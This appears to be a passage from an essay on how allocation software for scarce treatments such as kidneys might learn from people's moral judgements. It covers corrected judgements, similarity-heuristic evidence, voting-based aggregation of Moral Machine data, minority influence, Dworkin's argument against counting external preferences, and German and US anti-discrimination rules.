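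The main objection to using stated principles is that Maria may have written 100 only because an unequal number would look bad. That matters a great deal to a psychologist studying her private attitudes, but less to a designer who needs a rule Maria could defend to her patients. Goodin argues that people in public settings put aside arguments they could not use openly, and regards this as a useful filter on preferences. In Thai villages, for example, anthropologists found that people often planned to vote one way on public works and then voted another, because the community's interests came to matter more to them during the meetings.

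The wish for approval helps only if people approve of the right things. If Maria's colleagues all think that drinkers deserve to wait, she can say so without embarrassment, and her wish for approval will strengthen the prejudice instead of restraining it.

Her principle is also incomplete. The designer cannot tell from "women and men count equally" whether the software should draw lots, or from "all patients count equally" whether it should prefer a patient who would gain more years. The designer would still have to ask her about particular cases and then decide which of her answers to trust.

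### Following her considered judgements

The philosopher John Rawls proposed testing moral principles against considered judgements, the ones people make when nothing is likely to distort their moral sense. He set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. In his method of reflective equilibrium, people compare their remaining judgements with general principles and revise either until the two fit. A designer could use a similar approach to choose which of a person's judgements a system should follow.

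1. People sometimes judge badly because they are ignorant, confused or biased.
2. They accept that these are distortions, and criticise other people's judgements for them.
3. A judgement without these distortions therefore reflects a person's own values better than the original judgement did.
4. The system should follow the corrected judgement.

The most demanding version of this is to ask what an ideal observer would think. According to an online summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, the philosopher Roderick Firth described this observer as someone who knows every non-moral fact, can perceive or imagine everything relevant, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Nobody meets this standard, so a designer has to estimate what Maria would think if she came closer to it.

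Harsanyi makes a similar correction when defining what is good for people. A person's manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they had all the relevant information, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind. Harsanyi would count only true preferences, and would exclude some of those too, such as preferences that come from sadism, envy or malice.

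Goodin calls the general idea "laundering" preferences, and looks for reasons for it in people's own preferences. One reason is that people may wish they had different preferences, as Maria does if she regrets favouring women. Goodin concedes that this does not settle which preference to follow, since a strong desire might outweigh a weak wish not to have it. He suggests that the answer depends on people's self-image and self-respect.

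People may also agree to give up a preference if others do the same. For instance, female patients could agree not to benefit from women's loyalty to their own sex if male patients gave up the equivalent benefit.

### A proposal for correcting doctors' judgements

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, suggest how software might estimate considered judgements. Their example is a surgeon who woke at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others.

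The researchers would first ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney. After clarifying the list and checking it with new participants, they would ask people to choose between patients for whom the features conflict. They would then train a computer to predict each person's choices and correct its predictions in three ways.

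- **Ignorance.** They would give people different amounts of information and measure how their judgements change.
- **Confusion.** They would describe patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the complexity may have confused them.
- **Bias.** They would hide features that people think should not count, and then check whether patients who differ in those features still have different chances.

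That last check is necessary because other information can reveal a hidden feature. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg mention postal codes, which can indicate race and wealth. In Maria's case, a record of pregnancies could reveal a patient's sex even if the software isn't given it.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not want the software to replace the surgeon. If it agrees with him, he can be more confident, and if it disagrees, he has a reason to think again or consult the hospital's ethics committee. They acknowledge that they have not tested all of these corrections. Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court similarly predicted that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study that supported his prediction, which suggests that researchers can sometimes check what better-informed people would think.

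### Who decides what counts as bias

Correcting Maria's judgements gives the designer much power over the result. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg try to limit this power by asking people which features they consider irrelevant. In their preliminary surveys, the vast majority said that sex, race, religion, wealth and several other features should not influence who gets a kidney. If Maria agrees that sex should not matter, software that ignores it applies her own standard.

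If a doctor sincerely believes that women should come first, removing sex from that doctor's judgements would replace them with the majority's view. The designer might have good reason to do this, but could no longer describe the result as what the doctor really thinks.

Designers also influence the outcome by choosing which facts to provide. Suppose Maria gives low priority to a patient whose drinking destroyed his liver. She may change her mind if she is told how often such patients survive after a transplant, or how strongly genes affect drinking. A designer could instead tell her about the patients who died waiting for a liver. All of this information may be accurate, but it could push her in different directions.

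In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu propose software that would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like Firth's observer, but would also take the user's own principles and values into account. This would give the designer less opportunity to impose a moral view, but a user with a prejudiced principle would get consistent advice based on that prejudice.

### Choices that depend on what looks similar

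A designer can sometimes find unreliable judgements without first deciding which values are biased. In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018) asked 82 people in London to choose which of two groups of patients the National Health Service should treat. They excluded three who failed a basic check. Patients' health was described on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), and treatment would restore any patient to perfect health. Participants faced every pair from a list of groups three times, along with some other choices.

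| Group | Health without treatment | Gain per patient | Patients | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 48 | 2.40 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.09 | 27 | 2.43 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.13 | 19 | 2.47 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.17 | 15 | 2.55 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.22 | 12 | 2.64 |

In every pair, the lower group in the table is worse off and would gain more in total, so people who want the greatest total benefit and people who give priority to the worst-off should both choose it. Yet 58 per cent of participants favoured A over B, 54 per cent B over C and 52 per cent C over D. When the groups were further apart, most people chose the lower group, and only 32 per cent favoured A over D. In majority votes, A would therefore beat B, B would beat C, C would beat D and D would beat A.

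Voorhoeve and colleagues attribute this to a similarity heuristic, a mental short cut in which people ignore a feature on which two options look alike and decide by one on which they differ noticeably. On this account, people treat gains of 0.05 and 0.09 as similar and decide by the number of patients helped, 48 or 27. One participant chose A because it helped 21 more people and there was "only 0.04 difference in severity".

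The same people often chose very differently when the options had no similar features. About 86 per cent preferred to treat 10 people with a health level of 0.05 rather than 50 people at 0.80, although the total gain was slightly smaller. Almost half of all participants favoured the better-off group when choosing between A and B but the worse-off group in this choice. The similarity heuristic described the choices of 42 per cent of participants better than any other rule the researchers considered.

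Most participants were students, and the presentation may have strengthened the effect. The health levels were in smaller type than the numbers of patients, and participants had to work out the gains themselves. But if the small type had made people overlook health, they should have overlooked it in the other choices too.

Voorhoeve and colleagues conclude that these judgements are poor evidence of anyone's moral views. They conflict with the principles the same people follow elsewhere and with every standard theory of justice, and they are often cyclic, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. A psychological explanation alone would not discredit them. Some psychologists, for example, have explained the belief that harming is worse than failing to help as a product of a general dislike of losses, but several philosophers argue that the difference is morally important. A designer can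 check Maria's answers for conflicts and cycles without taking a view on what she ought to value.

The heuristic could also spoil the test of whether Maria uses sex only to break ties, which offers her a choice between saving 998 women and 1,000 men. Because the two numbers look alike, she might ignore them and choose by sex. The designer would then conclude that she values women's lives more, when she may only have overlooked two deaths. Asking about several pairs of numbers, including some that clearly differ, would give better evidence. Voorhoeve and colleagues did not test choices like these.

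### The three targets applied to each kind of favouritism

When patients differ in sex, all three approaches can lead to the same software. If the numbers are equal, Maria's choice when lots are available, her stated principle and her own list of irrelevant features all support drawing lots. If the numbers are unequal, her principle and Harsanyi's test both favour treating the larger group, as most people in Erlandsson's experiment chose to do. Only her forced choice conflicts with this, and she made it when she could not draw lots, the option she prefers, so a hospital that can draw lots has no reason to follow that choice.

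Age is different because many people favour the young on all three measures. Suppose Maria equates treating 130 adults with treating 100 children, but would treat four children instead of six adults. Both answers favour children when the numbers are equal, but the first implies that one child counts for 1.3 adults and the second implies at least 1.5. The first, a matching answer, has the advantage of giving a ratio directly, although anchoring may have made that ratio too low.

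Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe surveys in which most respondents said that age should matter, but ask whether age is only a proxy for life expectancy. A designer could find out by asking Maria to choose between a young patient and an older one who would each gain ten years. If she no longer favours the young patient, the software should count years gained and ignore age.

Some of a person's judgements about extra years of life may be unreliable. In a Canadian study that Voorhoeve and colleagues discuss, most senior health professionals would rather give 500 cancer patients 20 more years each than give 10,000 patients one more year each, although the total years gained are the same. Voorhoeve and colleagues suspect that this preference comes from the similarity heuristic, because a life with one extra year looks much like a life without it. If so, people may undervalue small gains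 for many older patients.

The approaches differ most over whether to count a patient's responsibility for their illness. People tend to choose against drinkers and smokers, and most of the respondents described by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also endorsed counting smoking and alcohol abuse, so Maria's choices and her principles may both penalise such patients. Only correcting her judgements could change the result. If Maria learns that the former drinker would do as well as the patient who never drank, and then stops favouring the latter, she was mistaken about the benefit. If she still favours that patient, she is probably acting on blame, and more facts about survival will not help.

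Harsanyi would exclude Maria's judgement as malicious if she wanted the drinker to suffer, but not if she thought it fair for people to bear the consequences of their choices. He admits he has no clear test for which interests are legitimate. The only recommendation the approaches share is that the software should count how much each patient would benefit. Whether it should also count blame depends on a moral argument that we cannot settle from Maria's answers.

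How to correct Maria's judgements about relatives depends on her role. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg list favouritism towards family and friends as a bias. Treating it as one makes sense for software that allocates a hospital's kidneys, even if Maria would in practice save her own daughter. Her stated principles probably forbid such favouritism too, since people tend to disapprove of favouring relatives in jobs that call for impartiality.

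The same correction would be absurd in software that helps her buy medicine for her daughter with her own money. An ideal observer has no child to favour, but could still approve of a rule that lets parents put their own children first. Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism, which judges general rules by their results, also leaves room for obligations to particular people.

The case of compatriots is like that of sex if Maria gives compatriots and foreigners equal weight when matching and favours compatriots only when forced to choose. But her forced choice may also reflect a duty to the people who pay for the health service. Before discarding it as a bias, the designer should ask whether she would treat a foreigner who lives in her country before a fellow citizen who has moved abroad. If she would, the software should consider who belongs to the health service and ignore nationality.

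## Whose judgements a system should follow

Even if the designer has worked out what Maria and everyone else really think about each kind of patient, people will still disagree. The software can give each kidney to only one patient, so the designer has to decide whose judgements count and how to combine them.

### Five groups who could decide

The public pays for the health service, and anyone may need it, so people have a claim to help decide how it ranks patients. But they may know little about the disease, and some hold views that a hospital should not adopt. The jurors in Philadelphia, for example, disfavoured people who injected drugs even when their prospects were better.

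*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects to taking ethics from crowds at all, because people can find a decision credible even if it isn't ethical. A designer who leaves race out of the survey to keep prejudice out of the software has already made an ethical choice, and the results no longer describe what the public thinks.

Patients have to live with the decision, and they know better than healthy people what a year on dialysis is like. But they are also competing for the same treatment. Older people in the Australian survey were much less likely to favour younger patients, so the ages of the patients on a panel could determine whether it favours the young. A panel drawn from the waiting list would also leave out everyone whose doctor never referred them.

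Doctors are best placed to estimate how much a treatment would help. A doctor may know that a former drinker would probably survive a transplant, but cannot work out from that whether the drinking should count against the patient. Most of the British and Norwegian doctors would penalise smoking but not dangerous sports, and no medical fact justifies that distinction.

Ethicists have more practice at spotting such inconsistencies, but they disagree with each other. For example, people who think like Harris would ignore the years a patient stands to gain, which people who think like Chappell would count. Whoever appoints a panel of ethicists therefore has much of the power over which judgements the system follows.

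Legislators answer to voters, and they can make one public rule for every hospital, which people can read before they fall ill. But children cannot vote and foreigners usually cannot, though both have a stake in how a service treats age and nationality. A legislature also cannot foresee every choice between two patients.

A health service can assign different judgements to different groups. Doctors can estimate survival, patients can describe life with a disease, and legislators can decide whether nationality or blame may count at all. Someone must still decide, for example, how many older patients it would take to outweigh one younger patient, and the members of any group will disagree.

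### A thousand ties

Suppose the hospital faces the same 1,000 ties between a woman and a man, and consults a large panel in which 77.5 per cent would pick the woman and the rest the man. This is the same split as in Erlandsson's choice between six women and six men. The table shows how many women would be treated under three rules, both with this split and with weaker or stronger support for women.

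| Rule | 51% favour women | 77.5% favour women | 99% favour women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Follow a randomly drawn panel member, with a new draw for each tie | About 510 | About 775 | About 990 |
| Draw lots between the patients | About 500 | About 500 | About 500 |

Majority rule turns a mild shared tendency into total exclusion because the same people vote on the same question in every tie. The side that wins the first vote wins all the others, and the 22.5 per cent in the minority never affect the result. In a parliament, by contrast, people who lose one vote may win the next because it is on a different subject.

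The vote also doesn't measure how much people care. Even if all of the 77.5 per cent who favoured women would switch to the men to save one more patient, women would still win every tie. If support for women fell from 51 to 49 per cent, all 1,000 places would go to men.

If the hospital randomly draws a new panel member to follow for each tie, men get about 225 places, and usually between 200 and 250. If it instead drew one person and followed them all year, women would have a 77.5 per cent chance of getting every place and men a 22.5 per cent chance.

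A new draw each time represents the panel's opinions in proportion, but it does not treat the patients fairly. Each man has a 22.5 per cent chance of treatment because of what other people think about men. Only a lottery between the patients gives both an equal chance, as Broome's argument requires.

Which answers the panel can give matters even more than how the hospital counts them. When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment of women and men, 97.9 per cent did. Their question was about cars, but suppose the panel answered the same way and the hospital took equal treatment to mean drawing lots. The choice between the two voting rules would then hardly matter. A majority vote would send all 1,000 ties to a lottery. Following random panel members would send about 979 there, and women would get between about 490 and 510 places.

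### Letting models of people vote

A hospital cannot hold a vote whenever two patients need the same kidney, and a self-driving car has even less time to consult people. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed using statistical models of people to predict how they would vote. Because ethicists have not agreed on the right principles, the researchers suggested approximating society's view in four steps.

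1. Ask many people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a set of weights to each person's choices, with one weight for each feature, such as the number of women or children saved.
3. Average the weights across everyone.
4. When a dilemma arises, score each possible outcome with the average weights and choose the highest score.

If βᵢ is the list of person *i*'s weights and there are N people, the average is

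β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + βₙ) / N, where n = N

and the score of an outcome with features x is β̄ · x, which means multiplying each feature by its average weight and adding up the results. The system would use this score only if there were no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

Noothigattu and colleagues built such a system from 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine. To test how much the averaging had distorted its decisions, they compared them with the result of a vote among the individual models, which they estimated by sampling. In 3,000 test cases, the decisions matched the estimated vote 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two possible outcomes and 95.1 per cent when there were ten.

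These figures show that averaging changes few results, but the individual models may still be inaccurate. Each visitor had made only about 14 choices. In a simulation with invented voters, even with 30 choices per voter, the method found the right winner only 84.3 per cent of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues also acknowledge that visitors may have been poorly informed, and that counting sex or profession when deciding who lives is contentious.

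Unlike the Moral Machine, a related project at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, took votes from only a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many of them made up to 100 choices, and the resulting models predicted their answers about 90 per cent of the time. A hospital could similarly consult a small group that knows the service well, although it would represent the public less well.

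Averaging does not prevent exclusion in the 1,000 ties. If two patients differ only in sex, the result depends on the average weight for being a woman. If that average is even slightly above zero, the woman wins every time. The average can also go against the majority. Suppose 60 people give being a woman a weight of 0.2 and 40 people give it −0.5. The average is −0.08, so men win all 1,000 ties even though most people favour women.

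### Minorities under averaging

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how this kind of averaging affects a minority of voters. Its model has two groups of voters, and everyone within a group has the same weights. All voters' weights have the same overall size, so nobody gains influence by having stronger preferences.

They picture each group's weights as an arrow. The angle between the two arrows measures how far the groups disagree. At 0 degrees they agree on every case, at 90 degrees on half, and at 180 degrees on none.

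If a minority making up 30 per cent of voters had its proportional share of influence, it would win 30 per cent of the cases on which the groups disagree. In the model, it wins 29.6 per cent when the angle is 30 degrees, 25.8 per cent at 90 degrees, 12.5 per cent at 150 degrees and none at 180 degrees. Choices between a woman and a man who are otherwise alike resemble the 180-degree case, because the voters have only one thing to disagree about and hold opposite views on it.

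These results assume everyone is honest. But whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its own true view. Feffer and colleagues prove that if neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. With a minority of 30 per cent, a stable outcome of this kind exists as long as the angle is below about 155 degrees.

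This kind of manipulation was unlikely on the Moral Machine because visitors could not enter their weights directly and would have had to know roughly what everyone else wanted. It is easier to imagine on a hospital panel of a few dozen people who know each other's views. The more serious problem for a public survey is that a minority can lose most of its influence even when everyone answers honestly.

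Other ways of combining weights also have drawbacks. Feffer and colleagues considered taking the median of each weight instead of the average, but in their model this lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following one person drawn at random gives the minority influence in proportion to its size and gives nobody a reason to lie, but economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone not drawn. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula alone can reconcile conflicting values, and want people to discuss their disagreements as well as vote.

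*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) addresses their criticism with rules that share influence proportionally over a series of decisions. The researchers tested these rules on Moral Machine data, using decisions on which different countries' models disagreed strongly. A single combined model performed much like ordinary approval voting, which suggests that it too favours majority opinions.

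In the 1,000 ties, a proportional rule could give men about 225 places without leaving the total to chance, but it would still need a way to choose which men got them. If it let the minority of voters decide a case after losing several in a row, a man's survival could depend on how many women the hospital had treated just before he arrived.

Dickerson and colleagues likewise wanted a language model's answers about kidney patients to reflect people's disagreement. But if a model imitated the panel's split on sex, a man would have less than a third of a woman's chance of treatment. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* reports that people's answers about kidneys are also unstable. A designer could therefore reproduce the split in one survey exactly and find a month later that many respondents had changed their answers.

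### Dworkin's argument against counting such preferences

All these voting rules give some weight to people's views about how others should fare. In a 1976 essay on law school admissions in The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a utilitarian calculation should give such views none.

Dworkin distinguished between personal preferences, about what people get themselves, and external preferences, about what other people get. For example, a patient's wish for a kidney is personal, while a healthy person's wish that the kidney should go to a woman is external.

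1. Satisfying as many preferences as possible seems to treat people as equals, because each preference counts according to its strength, whoever holds it.
2. If external preferences count too, a person's chance of getting something depends partly on how much others respect or like them.
3. A policy that depends on this does not treat people as equals.
4. Officials who justify a policy by the preferences it satisfies should therefore count only personal ones.

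Dworkin imagines a shortage of medicine in which many healthy citizens are racists who want a white man to get the medicine rather than a black man who needs it more. If officials count these wishes, the black man may lose out because of what others think of him. Kind wishes have a similar effect. If people who never swim want a new pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer benefits from their own preference and someone else's, which Dworkin calls double counting.

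The argument would exclude nearly all the survey answers about women, children, drinkers and foreigners, because the respondents were not choosing treatment for themselves. In the 1,000 ties, it would exclude both the 77.5 per cent and the 22.5 per cent. Only each patient's own wish to be treated would remain, and if those wishes are equally strong, they give no reason to prefer the woman.

### Whether the argument removes too much

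A reader named Michael Winger objected that welfare programmes and charity also depend on external preferences. Dworkin replied in The New York Review of Books in July 1976 that people may hold such preferences, and that nobody could be a liberal without some. A welfare programme can be justified because it is fair or meets people's own needs, but its popularity adds nothing to the case for it.

The same reply applies to favouring the young. On Dworkin's view, the fact that most people would save a child before an adult is no reason to do so. The child has had fewer years of life, which may be a reason, and it would be just as good a reason if most people rejected it. His argument rules out counting votes but does not affect the arguments about life-years and fair innings. Someone still has to judge those arguments, and Dworkin's argument does not help a designer choose who should do it.

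Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses a more fundamental objection from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. If a voter cares deeply about how others fare, ignoring that preference seems to undercount the voter. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it has to prove, since the extra preference is one too many only if it should not have counted at all. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase "double counting" only as a summary of his argument.

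Chang still excludes external preferences, because they conflict with the equal concern that makes utilitarianism attractive. The exclusion applies to preferences that come from affection as well as those that come from hatred. Suppose two girls need the same liver, and one has 20 relatives who want her to live while the other is an orphan. If the hospital counted the relatives' wishes, the orphan would lose because she has no family. Excluding those wishes seems right, even though there is nothing wrong with any of them.

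Dworkin seems to exclude too much when people's moral views concern their own share, because he would also discount a person's wish to have less so that others can have more. Suppose a woman of 80 turns down the last ventilator because she wants a younger patient to have it. If the hospital ignored her reason, it would treat her refusal as a mistake to correct. Chang would respect choices like hers, because she is deciding what happens to her and is not imposing her view on anyone. By the same reasoning, the hospital should not infer from her refusal that other 80-year-olds ought to do the same.

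The argument is therefore strong against letting survey majorities decide between patients, but weaker against letting patients act on their own values. A vote cannot separate the two kinds of preference because a ballot does not record the voter's reasons. Dworkin's solution was to give people rights that a majority cannot override.

### Limits in codes and laws

Germany set a limit of this kind for self-driving cars. The transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose report includes an ethical rule for unavoidable accidents. In iMOVE Australia's wording, the rule forbids distinguishing between people by personal features "(age, gender, physical or mental constitution)".

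The law firm Bird & Bird, in *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, says a former constitutional judge led the commission, which was made up of legal scholars, scientists and representatives of industry and the churches. It also reports that the government adopted an action plan in August 2017 to implement the rules. Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has included a similar ban on driverless vehicles weighing human lives by personal characteristics.

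The ban conflicts with most Moral Machine visitors' choices between young and old, but not with what most people told Bigman and Gray. Nationality is presumably a personal feature too, although the commission's wording does not mention it. It is less clear whether blame is one, since crossing against a red light is something a person does. The rules also concern accidents, in which a car has almost no information about anyone's prognosis, so it does not follow that a hospital must ignore how long a patient would live.

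A United States rule on medical software, published in the Federal Register in May 2024, prohibits the organisations it covers from using such software to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify software that uses these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. These requirements follow the wording in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, last checked in February 2026. The rule is in the part of the federal code that implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 45*.

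If software gave women all 1,000 places because most of a panel preferred women, that would be hard to reconcile with this rule, however large the majority. A lottery would not raise this problem. Noothigattu and colleagues' procedure leads to the same result, because it uses people's preferences only when the law does not settle the matter.

Whether a tool may use age is a harder question. The rule requires hospitals to look for tools that use age and to reduce the risk, which would make little sense if every use of age were already illegal. A tool that uses age to predict whether a treatment will work is easier to defend than one that puts a 10-year-old before a 40-year-old because most people would. A tool that counts expected years of life falls in between, because it can disadvantage older patients without using age as a reason in itself.

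National origin is also narrower than the preference for compatriots. It concerns where people or their ancestors come from, whereas a health service may ask whether a patient lives in the country or belongs to an insurance scheme. Software that ranked foreign-born residents below native-born ones would conflict with the rule, but the rule's list alone is not enough to determine whether software could put residents before visitors.

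The list does not include blame for an illness. A hospital would have to check whether a patient's addiction counts as a disability, but otherwise this rule leaves open whether a smoker should wait longer than someone who never smoked. Public opinion therefore has the most room to influence software on blame, and many survey respondents and doctors would penalise smokers and drinkers. If Dworkin is right, the number of people who hold this view gives a hospital no reason to adopt it. To penalise these patients, the hospital would need an argument that they have a weaker claim.
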